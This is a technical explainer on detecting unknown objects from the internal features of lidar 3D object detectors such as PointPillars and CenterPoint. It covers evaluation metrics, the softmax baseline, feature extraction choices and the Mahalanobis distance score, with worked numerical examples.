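# Detecting unknown objects from the internal features of lidar 3D object detectors

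## Lidar object detection and the problem of unknown objects

A lidar 3D object detector is a neural network that takes the measurements of a laser scanner, usually one mounted on a car, and returns boxes around nearby objects, each with a label such as car or pedestrian. Its designers fix the list of labels before training, and the detector can give one of those labels to an object that is not on the list. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained PointPillars, a fast detector, to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. It labelled a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86, and a signboard as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. A car that acts on such a label may brake hard when it doesn't need to.

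One remedy is to examine the detection's features, the vector of internal numbers that the network computes for each box. An engineer can measure how far this vector is from the vectors of real cars and pedestrians. The hope is that a bike rack mislabeled as a pedestrian will still have features unlike any real pedestrian's.

### What the sensor measures and what the detector returns

Lidar (light detection and ranging) sends out infrared laser light and measures the time $\tau$ until the echo returns. The distance to the reflecting surface is $R = \tfrac{1}{2}c\tau$, where $c$ is the speed of light (Guo, 2025, *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*). An echo that returns after 400 nanoseconds therefore comes from a surface 60 metres away. The scanner repeats this measurement in many directions, and each echo gives one point in space. Together, the points form a point cloud,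 a sparse three-dimensional record of the surfaces around the car.

Each lidar point has a position and an intensity, which measures how much laser energy came back. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, rate lidar as highly reliable for locating objects but poor at recognising them, which cameras do better. This weakness matters because a detector may have to classify a narrow, upright object at the roadside as a person from only a few dozen points.

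The detector's input is a list of points with four numbers each: x, y, z and intensity. For every object it finds, it returns a box of seven numbers (three for the centre, three for length, width and height, one for the heading), a class, and a raw score, called a logit, for each class on its list. A formula turns the logits into a confidence between 0 and 1, and a threshold removes the boxes with low confidence. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for the objects in their tests, and the bike rack and the signboard scored well above it.

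### Why "unknown" is hard to define for a detector

An input from outside the training data is usually called out of distribution (OOD). OOD is easy to define for a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. If the training set consists of handwritten digits, any image without a handwritten digit is OOD.

Huang and colleagues use the bike rack example to show where the classifier's definition of an unknown object fails for detectors. A detector is trained on foreground classes, which it should put boxes around, and a background class, which includes everything else in the scene, such as walls, bushes, bins and poles. Together these classes cover every possible object. By the classifier's definition, then, nothing is new to a detector, and the bike rack is just background that it misclassified.

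No training set contains every kind of object outside the labelled classes. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021), which uses camera images, divides these objects into two groups. "Known unknowns" appear in the training images without a label, so the detector learns to ignore them. "Unknown unknowns" do not appear in the training images, and Miller and colleagues consider only these to cause true open-set errors. Nobody can separate the two groups in an ordinary dataset, because the annotators labelled neither. Miller and colleagues therefore chose some of the labelled classes to treat as unknown and deleted every training image that contained an object from those classes.

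Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, did much the same for lidar. They used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and treated nine of its rarer categories as unknown, including animals, debris and strollers. They then removed every training scene containing one of these objects, because the detector could otherwise have learned to treat strollers, for example, as background and might then have missed them in the test. This removed about 35% of the training data, but the detector's mean average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy) fell only from 55.6 to 54.1.

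*Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) points out that unknown objects can belong to any class, so a detector meant to find them all would have to put a box on every "object" in view. One of its proposals is to limit detection to unknown members of a super-class that the known classes share, such as animal species.

Scoring methods avoid the question of which things in the world deserve a box, because they score boxes the detector has already drawn. *HD-OOD3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2024) contrasts two designs. Open-set detection adds "unknown" to the list of classes, which in earlier work has reduced accuracy on the known ones. OOD detection leaves each box and its class unchanged and adds a novelty score, which is higher the less the detection resembles the known objects.

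### Huang's eight categories

Huang and colleagues sort objects into eight types by whether the object is foreground or background, whether the training data represents it, and whether the detector puts a box on it. The examples for types 3 to 7 are theirs.

| Type | Object | Represented in training? | Gets a box? | Example | Target of the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreground | Yes | Yes | An ordinary car, found | No |
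| 2 | Foreground | Yes | No | An ordinary car, missed | No |
| 3 | Foreground | No | Yes | A cyclist with a dog on his back, found | Yes |
| 4 | Foreground | No | No | A person in a costume, missed | No |
| 5 | Background | Yes | Yes | A common traffic cone taken for a pedestrian | Yes |
| 6 | Background | Yes | No | A common bush, left alone | No |
| 7 | Background | No | Yes | An uncommon bike rack taken for a person | Yes |
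| 8 | Background | No | No | A rare roadside object, left alone | No |

They count types 3 to 8 as out of distribution because they measure novelty only against the foreground training data. Their scores apply to types 3, 5 and 7, the ones that come with a box.

This notion is looser than that of Miller and colleagues, who would count the traffic cone in row 5 as an ordinary mistake because the training scenes contained cones. The difference probably matters less than it seems for a feature-based score. Such a score compares the cone with cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and it can be high whether or not cones appeared in the background during training.

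Type 3 is awkward because the detector's label is correct. A cyclist with a dog on his back is still a cyclist, so a high novelty score would cast doubt on a correct detection. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists anomalous samples of a familiar class as a separate kind of novelty, and gives the example of a vehicle with a large bullbar. Huang and colleagues left inserting such objects into test scenes to future work, so their results concern types 5 and 7. Those two types also fit the plain meaning of "unknown object", which is an object whose class is not among the detector's training classes.

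Rows 2, 4, 6 and 8 have no box, so a method that scores detections cannot score them. Huang and colleagues leave type 4 to separate research on missed objects, and they argue that undetected background (types 6 and 8) does no harm to the detector or to the systems that use its output. This argument is reasonable for a bush at the roadside but not for a deer in the road. Because a deer is not a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist, the scheme treats it as background and does not count missing it as an error.

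*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) also uses a deer as an example. A detector trained without animals may misclassify the deer or fail to detect it, and the paper treats both outcomes as dangerous. A novelty score doesn't help if the detector misses the deer.

Detectors often produce no detection at all for an unknown object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard benchmark for camera detectors and found no detections in up to 59% of the images in one of its sets with unknown objects. Earlier published scores for that set therefore describe only the remaining images, which may be as few as 41%. Lidar detectors also miss many unknown objects. In the tests of Soum-Fontez and colleagues on the Argoverse 2 driving data, only about a quarter of the unknown objects had a matching detection.

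### AUROC, FPR-95 and AUPR-E

Three figures recur in nearly every test of a novelty score, and a small invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a detector has put boxes on 20 known objects and 4 unknown ones, with these novelty scores:

| Novelty score | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Known objects | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

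As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. Here the groups are unknown and known objects. Pairing each of the 4 unknown objects with each of the 20 known ones gives 80 pairs. The unknown object with a score of 9 outscores all 20 known ones, the one with 6 outscores 19, the one with 4 outscores 18 and the one with 2 outscores 10. The unknown object therefore scores higher in 67 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

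FPR-95 is the percentage of unknown objects accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known objects, so lower is better. In the example, this threshold is 5, since 19 of the 20 known objects score 5 or less. Two of the four unknown objects, with scores of 4 and 2, are also accepted, which gives an FPR-95 of 50%.

FPR stands for false positive rate. In this literature the "positives" are the known objects, so a false positive is an unknown object mistaken for a known one. Readers who think of the score as an alarm may confuse this with a false alarm, which is a known object that scores above the threshold. The definition fixes the share of false alarms at 5% of known objects.

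Kösel and colleagues count 204,528 known objects and 4,513 unknown ones in the nuScenes validation set. If a detector found all the known objects, a threshold that wrongly flags five per cent of them as unknown would produce more than 10,000 false alarms, over twice the number of unknown objects.

AUPR-E, the area under the precision-recall curve with unknown objects as the positive class, reflects this imbalance. If we rank the objects in the example from highest to lowest score, we can calculate the share of unknown objects in the list up to and including each unknown one. These shares are 1/1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/14, and their average, a common way of computing the area, is 64%. A random score would get roughly the share of unknown objects in the whole set, here 4 in 24, or 17%.

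With ten times as many known objects and the same spread of scores, AUROC and FPR-95 would not change, but AUPR-E would drop to 33%. An AUPR-E of 20% may therefore be a respectable result on a dataset where one object in fifty is unknown, and AUPR-E values are not comparable between datasets with different proportions of unknown objects. AUPR-S, which treats the known objects as positives, rises when they are more common. They are so common in nuScenes that every method Kösel and colleagues tried had an AUPR-S above 99%.

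### The softmax baseline

Before anyone looks at features, there is a cheaper candidate for a novelty score in the detector's own output. The softmax function turns the logits $l_1, \dots, l_K$ for the $K$ known classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{l_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating a low maximum among these probabilities as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The novelty score is then one minus the maximum.

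The largest probability is a misleading measure of confidence because the exponential inflates small differences between logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, the largest probability is 0.67, and raising the first logit to 4 increases it to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Yet the top probability still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the digits tended to score even higher. It can therefore still be useful as a novelty score, which only has to rank inputs.

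Applying the baseline to lidar requires a small change. PointPillars normally computes a separate confidence for each class with a sigmoid function, so the values need not add up to one. Huang and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax and report that detection performance was comparable to the original. Kösel and colleagues used another detector, CenterPoint. They joined its raw outputs for all classes, applied a softmax and took the maximum. On nuScenes, this maximum gave an FPR-95 of 44.6%, compared with 63.0% for CenterPoint's ordinary confidence.

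Both cases used the same detector and boxes. One plausible reason for the gap is that the softmax depends on the differences between logits, while the ordinary confidence depends on the value of the top one. Kösel and colleagues show a stroller that CenterPoint had detected as a bicycle and several pedestrians. Such an object can have a fairly high top logit and a second logit close to it.

The detector's ordinary confidence is therefore a weaker baseline for judging feature-based scores than the softmax maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the softmax maximum as a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass", and this still holds in lidar. *ALOOD* trains extra layers to match lidar features to text descriptions. With one version of CenterPoint, its method reached an AUROC of 91.2%, compared with 90.4% for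 the softmax maximum. The lead was wider on FPR-95, at 38.8% against 46.0%. The softmax maximum needs no extra layers and no stored statistics about the training objects.

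## How a detector produces the feature vector that is scored

A lidar detector computes a grid of vectors that covers the whole scene. To score a box, an engineer has to choose which layer of the network to read and where on its grid to read it. These choices matter. In one test on nuScenes, reading a different layer cut the FPR-95 by almost 20 percentage points.

### A car's path through PointPillars

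*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) divides the ground into squares 0.16 metres wide and treats each as the base of a pillar, a vertical column with no divisions by height. Its network for cars covers 70.4 metres ahead of the sensor and 40 metres to each side, or 440 by 500 pillars. A car 3.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide stands on about 24 by 10 of them. Many of these contain no lidar points, because the laser mostly hits the sides of the car that face it. Over the whole scene, about 97% of the pillars are empty.

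The network adds five numbers to each point's original four. Three are the point's offsets from the mean of all points in its pillar, and two are its horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre. The network keeps at most 12,000 pillars and 100 points in each. If a pillar has more than 100 points, the network picks 100 at random, and if it has fewer, the network fills the remaining places with zeros.

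Next comes a simplified PointNet, a small network for unordered sets of points. It applies the same linear layer to every point, normalises the results (BN below) and sets negative values to zero (ReLU). This gives 64 numbers per point. For each of the 64 channels, the network then keeps only the largest value in the pillar:

$$h_c = \max_{i=1,\dots,n} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{BN}(w_c^\top p_i)\big), \qquad c = 1,\dots,64$$

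Here $p_i$ is the nine-number description of point $i$, and $w_c$ holds the learned weights for channel $c$. If three points have the values 0.2, 1.1 and 0.7 in one channel, the pillar's value in that channel is the maximum, 1.1. The order of the points doesn't affect the result. The pillar's vector has 64 numbers however many points the pillar contains, but more points make a high maximum more likely.

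The network puts these vectors back at their pillars' positions to form an image-like grid seen from above. The grid has no vertical axis, so any difference in height profile between a pedestrian and a tree trunk has to be encoded in the 64-number vectors of a few pillars. Lang and colleagues report that their detector easily confuses pedestrians with poles and tree trunks, so the features of such objects may well be similar too.

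A 2D convolutional backbone processes the grid in three blocks, at one half, one quarter and one eighth of the original resolution. The network then brings all three outputs to half resolution and concatenates them, so each cell is 0.32 metres wide and holds 384 numbers.

| Stage of the car network | Shape | What the dimensions are |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 9 × 12,000 × 100 | Numbers per point, pillars, points per pillar |
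| After the linear layer | 64 × 12,000 × 100 | Channels, pillars, points per pillar |
| After max-pooling | 64 × 12,000 | Channels, pillars |
| Grid seen from above | 64 × 500 × 440 | Channels, grid cells |
| Backbone output | 384 × 250 × 220 | Channels, grid cells |

Each 3×3 convolution widens the area that a cell's vector depends on. The three blocks have 4, 6 and 6 such layers, and this area is a square 2.4 metres wide after the first block, 9.4 metres after the second and 23.5 metres after the third. The final vector at the car's centre can therefore include information about the whole car and a good deal of the street around it.

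The detection head places anchor boxes at every cell. These are templates of a fixed size (3.9 by 1.6 by 1.5 metres for cars) in two perpendicular orientations. The head uses the cell's 384 numbers to compute a class score for each anchor and the corrections that turn the anchor into a predicted box. Many neighbouring anchors produce a box for the same car, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it.

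The surviving box comes from one anchor at one cell, so that cell's vector is the obvious one to score. The vector also has to contain the information the head uses to predict the car's size, heading and exact position. Two ordinary cars can therefore have different vectors just because one is parked across the road.

### The same car in CenterPoint

*Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) introduces CenterPoint, a detector that uses no anchors and learns to mark the centres of objects on a map. It can start from pillars or from voxels, which are small boxes that also divide the height. On nuScenes, the voxel version covers 51.2 metres in each horizontal direction with voxels of 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.2 metres, giving a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 by 40.

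Almost all of these voxels are empty, so the first layers are sparse 3D convolutions, which compute results only at or near occupied voxels. These layers reduce the horizontal grid eightfold along each side, to 128 by 128 cells of 0.8 metres. The network then stacks the remaining height levels into the channels of a flat map. A 2D backbone processes this map, and the neck merges feature maps of different resolutions. In the version Kösel and colleagues used, the neck map has 512 channels. Our car covers about five by two cells of this map.

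A shared convolution processes the neck map and passes the result to the detection heads. One head produces a heatmap for each class, with values between 0 and 1. The training target is a smooth bump around the centre of each annotated object. At inference, a cell counts as a detection if its value is higher than those of its eight neighbours. Other heads predict the rest of the box at that cell: a two-number correction to the position, the height above ground, three dimensions, two numbers for the heading and two for the velocity.

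Yin and colleagues train these box values only at the true centres of objects. A vector one cell away contributes to the heatmap, but the network is not trained to predict a box from it, so it may be a poor substitute for the vector at the centre.

### Four ways to take one vector

To score a detection from PointPillars, Huang and colleagues take the feature vector at the single cell whose anchor produced the box. They don't use the whole feature map, as many image classification methods do, because it would include features of other objects in the scene. When they collect vectors of known objects, they take one from every cell with an anchor that overlaps an annotated object closely enough to count as a match.

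One object can therefore supply several vectors, and Huang and colleagues treat these as independent samples. The original PointPillars matching rule for cars requires an overlap of 0.6 (the shared area divided by the combined area). On a grid of 0.32-metre cells, a car with the anchor's size and heading, centred on a cell, would match at nine cells: seven along its length and one on each side. A pedestrian of the anchor's size would match at one. The nine vectors from one car are probably very similar, so they capture much less of the variety among cars than vectors from nine different cars would.

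Kösel and colleagues instead read the neck map of CenterPoint at the exact centre of the box. The centre usually falls between the centres of four cells, so they use bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four vectors:

$$f = (1-a)(1-b)F_{00} + a(1-b)F_{10} + (1-a)b\,F_{01} + ab\,F_{11}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, give the position of the box centre among the four cell centres. If the box centre lies a quarter of the way across in one direction and halfway in the other, the weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. This weighting makes the vector change gradually as an object moves, whereas reading only the nearest cell would make it jump at every cell boundary.

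Soum-Fontez and colleagues apply 3×3 max-pooling to CenterPoint's feature map before they read it. Each cell receives, channel by channel, the largest value among itself and its eight neighbours. They also interpolate at the predicted centre. To see what each change contributed, they trained several versions of a small classifier on Argoverse 2, using the true labels of the unknown objects:

| Change to the classifier | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E |
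|---|---|---|---|
| None (192-channel map, nearest cell) | 85.2% | 52.6% | 17.6% |
| 512-channel map | 77.3% | 66.9% | 10.2% |
| Interpolation | 85.4% | 51.6% | 17.8% |
| 3×3 max-pooling | 88.7% | 44.5% | 26.5% |
| 512-channel map and interpolation | 88.6% | 43.2% | 27.1% |
| All three, plus a different training loss | 88.6% | 51.1% | 20.0% |

Pooling produced the largest gain of any single change. Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute this to the vector including information from a wider area, which they give as 2.1 metres in radius. Their explanation makes sense for a car whose visible side lies a cell or two from its centre.

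The table needs some caution because the paper gives one figure for each version and no spread over repeated runs. The 512-channel map made results worse on its own and interpolation barely changed them, yet the two together worked about as well as pooling. It is hard to tell whether this is a real interaction or chance. The full method's AUROC also differs between this table (88.6%) and the main results (86.8%).

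The AUPR-S values, which I left out of the table, are even stranger. They stay between 70% and 79% in every version without the different loss. Known objects outnumber unknown ones by about 49 to 1 in the annotations, so a random ordering would score about 98%. Soum-Fontez and colleagues interpret the low values as a loss of detection performance on known classes, but they had frozen the detector, so its boxes and labels could not have changed.

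*LS-VOS* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2023) takes the vector from a later stage of a different kind of detector, PV-RCNN (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2020). PV-RCNN first proposes boxes from a voxel backbone, then refines each one with a second set of features. It selects a few thousand lidar points as keypoints and gives each a vector that combines voxel features from several layers. For each proposed box, it lays out a regular 6 by 6 by 6 grid, gathers features from the keypoints around each grid position and condenses the result into one vector for the box.

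Piroli and colleagues take this vector from the successor, PV-RCNN++, which keeps the same grid step. *PV-RCNN++* (2022) describes an unrelated design with the same name. Because the grid stretches with the box, its positions are about 0.65 metres apart along a car 3.9 metres long but 0.13 metres apart along a box 0.8 metres long. This samples small objects much more finely than a fixed cell of 0.8 metres does. But a badly placed or badly sized box moves all 216 positions.

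None of these papers compares all four approaches in a controlled experiment. The approaches use different detectors and datasets, and only the pooling and interpolation results come from the same detector and data. The papers also define unknowns differently. Piroli and colleagues label a box OOD if it overlaps too little with an annotated object, so a poorly placed box on a real car also counts as OOD.

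### Which layer to read

Huang and colleagues tried four layers of PointPillars: the outputs of the three backbone blocks (conv2x, conv4x and conv8x) and the final backbone output. The Mahalanobis distance and normalizing flows worked best with the final output. The one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the known vectors, worked best with conv8x, but its AUROC was still only 65%.

For the Mahalanobis distance, the final backbone output also beat the logits by a large margin. The paper reports only the best layer for each method, so the gaps between the other layers are unknown. Choosing the layer by its results on the test objects slightly inflates the published scores.

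The final output of PointPillars joins fine features from the first block to coarse ones from the third. Huang and colleagues enlarged the smaller maps by copying each cell's vector to the finer cells it covers. With pillars of 0.16 metres, a conv8x cell is 1.28 metres wide, so two pedestrians walking side by side could have the same conv8x vector, though they would usually have different vectors in the final output.

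Kösel and colleagues made a similar comparison in CenterPoint on nuScenes. They trained a separate classifier for each group of layers:

| Layers read | FPR-95 | AUROC | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse 3D layers | 56.4% | 84.9% | 9.7% |
| First flat (2D) layer | 46.4% | 87.4% | 12.3% |
| 2D backbone | 39.1% | 88.9% | 19.7% |
| Neck | 37.0% | 89.0% | 24.7% |

Later layers did better on every measure, although the AUROC hardly changed between the backbone and the neck. Kösel and colleagues attribute the trend to the more aggregated semantic information in later layers.

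Their test does not show which layer is best for a density score. A trained classifier can learn to ignore channels that are irrelevant to novelty, but a density score fitted to the known objects has no unknown examples from which to learn this. The classifiers also received the box and the class scores as inputs. With the neck vector alone, the FPR-95 was 39.5%. The sparse layers may also have been at a disadvantage because Kösel and colleagues flattened their features by summing over height, which discards the object's vertical arrangement.

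Studies on images have found the opposite. Huang and colleagues contrast their one-class SVM with an image classification study by Abdelzad and colleagues, in which features from early layers separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs well. Kösel and colleagues describe a similar finding for camera detectors. SAFE reads backbone layers that combine batch normalization with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. It uses these layers because they react strongly to unfamiliar objects. In CenterPoint, only the sparse 3D layers have both properties, and they gave the worst results in the table above.

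One likely reason is that a single early vector may cover only part of the object. An image classifier classifies the whole image, so a method can use the entire early feature map. In PointPillars, a conv2x vector at the centre of a car depends on a square that extends 1.2 metres in each direction. The front and rear of a 3.9-metre car are almost two metres from the centre, so they do not affect the vector. An early layer might work better with features gathered from the whole box, but neither study tested this.

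### Empty centres, neighbours and misplaced boxes

Yin and colleagues note that the sensor often records points on the side of an object but not at its centre. A vector read at the centre may therefore come from a cell with no lidar points. In the sparse layers of CenterPoint, such a cell can be blank, which may be another reason these layers give poor results. The later 2D layers fill it with information from the cells around it.

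CenterPoint's second stage gives some idea of how well this works. It reads the map again at the centre of the box and at the centres of its four sides, and uses these five vectors to refine the box. On the Waymo Open Dataset, another large collection of driving scenes, the accuracy score for vehicles rose from 66.5 to 68.0 with the centre vector alone and to 68.3 with all five. Most of the gain came from the centre vector, which suggests that it already contains much of the information from the visible surfaces. However, these figures measure detection accuracy, and a novelty score might benefit more from the sides.

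A box can even contain no points. For their entry in a nuScenes competition, Yin and colleagues deleted all such boxes, which raised the mean average precision from 67.7 to 68.2. Without this filter, each empty box would still have a feature vector and a novelty score that depend entirely on its surroundings. Checking for empty boxes before scoring takes little computation and seems worthwhile.

Neighbouring objects can influence the vector of an object that does have points. The convolutions mix information over many metres, so reading a single cell limits this leakage but cannot prevent it. Pooling over a 3×3 block adds to the leakage, because with 0.8-metre cells the block is 2.4 metres wide and can easily contain several people. Max pooling takes the maximum separately in each channel, so the result may combine values from different people and match no single cell on the map.

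Features read from a proposed box can also include information from outside the object. Shi and colleagues explain that the grid step in PV-RCNN can collect keypoints outside the box, which they consider an advantage because it helps correct the box's position. In novelty scoring, these keypoints could make an ordinary pedestrian look unusual beside an unusual object, or a strange object look more ordinary among pedestrians. The papers do not measure how often either happens.

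The last difficulty is a mismatch between the boxes used to learn what known objects look like and the boxes that receive scores:

| Study | Vectors used for fitting or training | Vectors scored |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | All cells with a matching anchor | The cell that produced the box |
| Kösel and colleagues | Centres of annotated boxes | Centres of predicted boxes |
| Soum-Fontez and colleagues | Centres of predicted boxes | Centres of predicted boxes |
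| Piroli and colleagues | Predicted boxes, sorted by overlap with annotations | Predicted boxes |

Kösel and colleagues used annotated boxes because their classifier learns from known objects artificially rescaled to look unfamiliar, and the detector missed most of these. But an annotated centre is more accurate than a predicted one. Their evaluation accepts predictions up to 0.5 metres from the true centre, which is more than half the width of a 0.8-metre cell. A known object with a slightly misplaced box can therefore have a vector unlike those used in training.

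Annotated boxes also bring in known objects that the detector would never find, such as cars with only a few points. In a density score, these would widen the range of vectors treated as familiar. Huang and colleagues' extra cells could have the same effect, since they include anchors almost a metre from the car's centre. Piroli and colleagues avoid this by treating only well-placed predictions as known. As a result, a real car with a badly placed box can get a high score, which is intended under their definition of OOD.

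Using predicted boxes for both steps removes one mismatch, but another remains if the boxes come from the detector's own training scenes. The detector has adjusted its weights to those objects, so their vectors may be more tightly grouped than those of new cars. A threshold meant to flag 5% of known objects could then flag considerably more on the road. It is safer to set the threshold with predicted boxes from scenes the detector has not trained on.

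## The Mahalanobis score step by step

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean of a group, in units of the group's own spread in each direction. Suppose that a car's feature vector had only two numbers, which vary independently around a mean of (0, 0) with variances of 4 and 0.25, and so have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean in ordinary distance, but (2, 0) is one standard deviation away and (0, 2) is four, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. If both numbers follow a bell curve, about one car in three has a first number at least one standard deviation from the mean, but only about one in 16,000 has a second number at least four standard deviations from it.

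### The algorithm

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a novelty score for image classifiers. The basic method needs no unknown objects and leaves the trained network as it is. Applied to a lidar detector, it has six steps:

1. Run the detector on its training scenes and collect a feature vector $f_i$ for each known object, along with the object's class $y_i$.
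2. Compute the mean vector of each class $c$, where $N_c$ is the number of vectors in the class:
$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f_i$$
3. Estimate the spread around these means. Lee and colleagues use one covariance matrix for all classes, computed from all $N$ vectors:
$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f_i-\mu_c)(f_i-\mu_c)^\top$$
The alternative is a separate matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class.
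4. For a new detection with feature vector $f$, compute the squared distance to every class:
$$D_c^2(f) = (f-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$$
5. Keep the smallest of these values as the novelty score.
6. Score known objects from held-out scenes and set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of them fall below it.

The covariance matrix contains the variance of each channel and the covariance of each pair of channels. The covariances matter because a combination of values can be unusual even when each value is ordinary. If two channels have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1.05, and the point (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20.

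Step 5 ignores the detector's predicted label, so a bike rack labelled as a pedestrian can get a low score because its features resemble a cyclist's. Measuring only the distance to the predicted class would flag the bike rack, but also real cyclists mislabelled as pedestrians. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) also ignores the predicted label in its detector score.

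The threshold in step 6 fixes the share of false alarms over all known objects together. With 2,000 held-out detections, it rejects the 100 with the highest scores. If 1,900 of the detections are cars and 100 are pedestrians, the rejected detections could in principle be all the pedestrians. A separate threshold for each class would prevent this, provided each class has enough held-out objects.

### The link to the Gaussian density

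The squared distance is part of the formula for a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in several dimensions. For a class with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, the log-density at $f$ is

$$\log p(f\mid c) = -\tfrac12 D_c^2(f) - \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c - \tfrac{k}{2}\log 2\pi$$

where $k$ is the number of channels. The last term is a constant. The log-determinant measures how widely the class spreads, since a wide Gaussian has to be lower everywhere to keep its total probability at one. With a shared covariance, this term is also the same for every class, and the nearest class is the one with the highest density.

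With separate covariances, the plain distance favours widely spread classes. Suppose the two-number example also has a class of trucks, with a variance of 16 in both directions and a mean 15 units from the point (0, 2). The point is 3.75 standard deviations from the trucks and 4 from the cars, so the plain distance matches it to the trucks. Adding the log-determinant, which is 0 for cars and about 5.5 for trucks, to the squared distance gives 16 for cars and 19.6 for trucks, so the density is higher under the car class. Without the log-determinant, a varied class makes too much of the space around it look familiar, so an engineer who fits separate covariances should include it.

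Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by linking it to the softmax. If the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the terms quadratic in $f$ cancel when Bayes' rule compares the classes. The class probabilities then have exactly the form of a softmax layer, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and a constant for each class. They conclude that the features of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian too. However, a softmax layer does not imply Gaussian features, because it can also classify features that are far from Gaussian. The argument is even weaker for CenterPoint's neck map, because more convolutions lie between that map and the class scores.

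### Why the narrow directions matter

The score still worked well for Lee and colleagues, who trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as unknown inputs. The plain distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the softmax maximum. Changing each input slightly to reduce its distance and taking a weighted sum of the distances from several layers together raised the AUROC to 99.1%. Huang and colleagues describe only the plain distance, read from one layer at a time, so 93.9% is the fairer reference point for their method.

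Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, considered the shared covariance implausible and looked for another reason for the good results. They rewrote the squared distance as a sum over the principal directions of the covariance matrix:

$$D_c^2(f) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $y_j$ is the offset from the mean along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction. A small variance in the denominator makes even a small offset count heavily. They then computed the score from parts of this sum, again with CIFAR-10 and house numbers:

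| Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9% |
| The 9 with the largest variance | 88.1% |
| The other 503 | 94.1% |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 89.3% |

The nine widest directions accounted for about 70% of the variance but added nothing to the result. In a similar split, a classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with the nine widest directions, the same as with all directions, and only 20.5% with the rest. The novelty score seems to depend on information that the network hardly uses to tell the classes apart.

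This may explain why Huang and colleagues got much better results from the backbone features of PointPillars than from its logits. The logits are a handful of numbers trained to separate the classes, so few narrow directions can remain in them.

### Huang's running estimate

Huang and colleagues fitted their Gaussians on KITTI, an older driving dataset, using the 3,712 frames on which they had trained PointPillars. They updated the means and covariance in batches of 64 over five epochs, or passes through the data. A running update of this kind avoids storing every vector. If $n$ vectors so far have mean $\mu$ and scatter matrix $M$ (the sum of the products in step 3), and a new batch of $m$ vectors has mean $\mu_b$ and scatter $M_b$, the exact update for one class is

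$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{m}{n+m}(\mu_b-\mu), \qquad M' = M + M_b + \frac{nm}{n+m}(\mu_b-\mu)(\mu_b-\mu)^\top$$

Dividing the final scatter by the number of vectors gives the covariance. Apart from rounding, the result equals the covariance computed from all the vectors at once.

Huang and colleagues do not state their update rule or whether the three classes share a covariance. With the exact rule, four more passes over identical vectors would change nothing. The extra passes would matter if random changes to the scenes produced new vectors each time, or if the update gave recent batches more weight. Such weighting would be risky because 64 vectors vary in at most 63 independent directions, and the final backbone output has 384 channels.

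### Too many numbers to estimate

A covariance matrix for the 512-channel neck map of CenterPoint has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries. Separate matrices for the ten known nuScenes classes would have over 1.3 million in total. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, a 2020 study of anomaly detection, explains that a covariance estimate is reliable only when there are many more feature vectors than channels. With fewer vectors than channels, the matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

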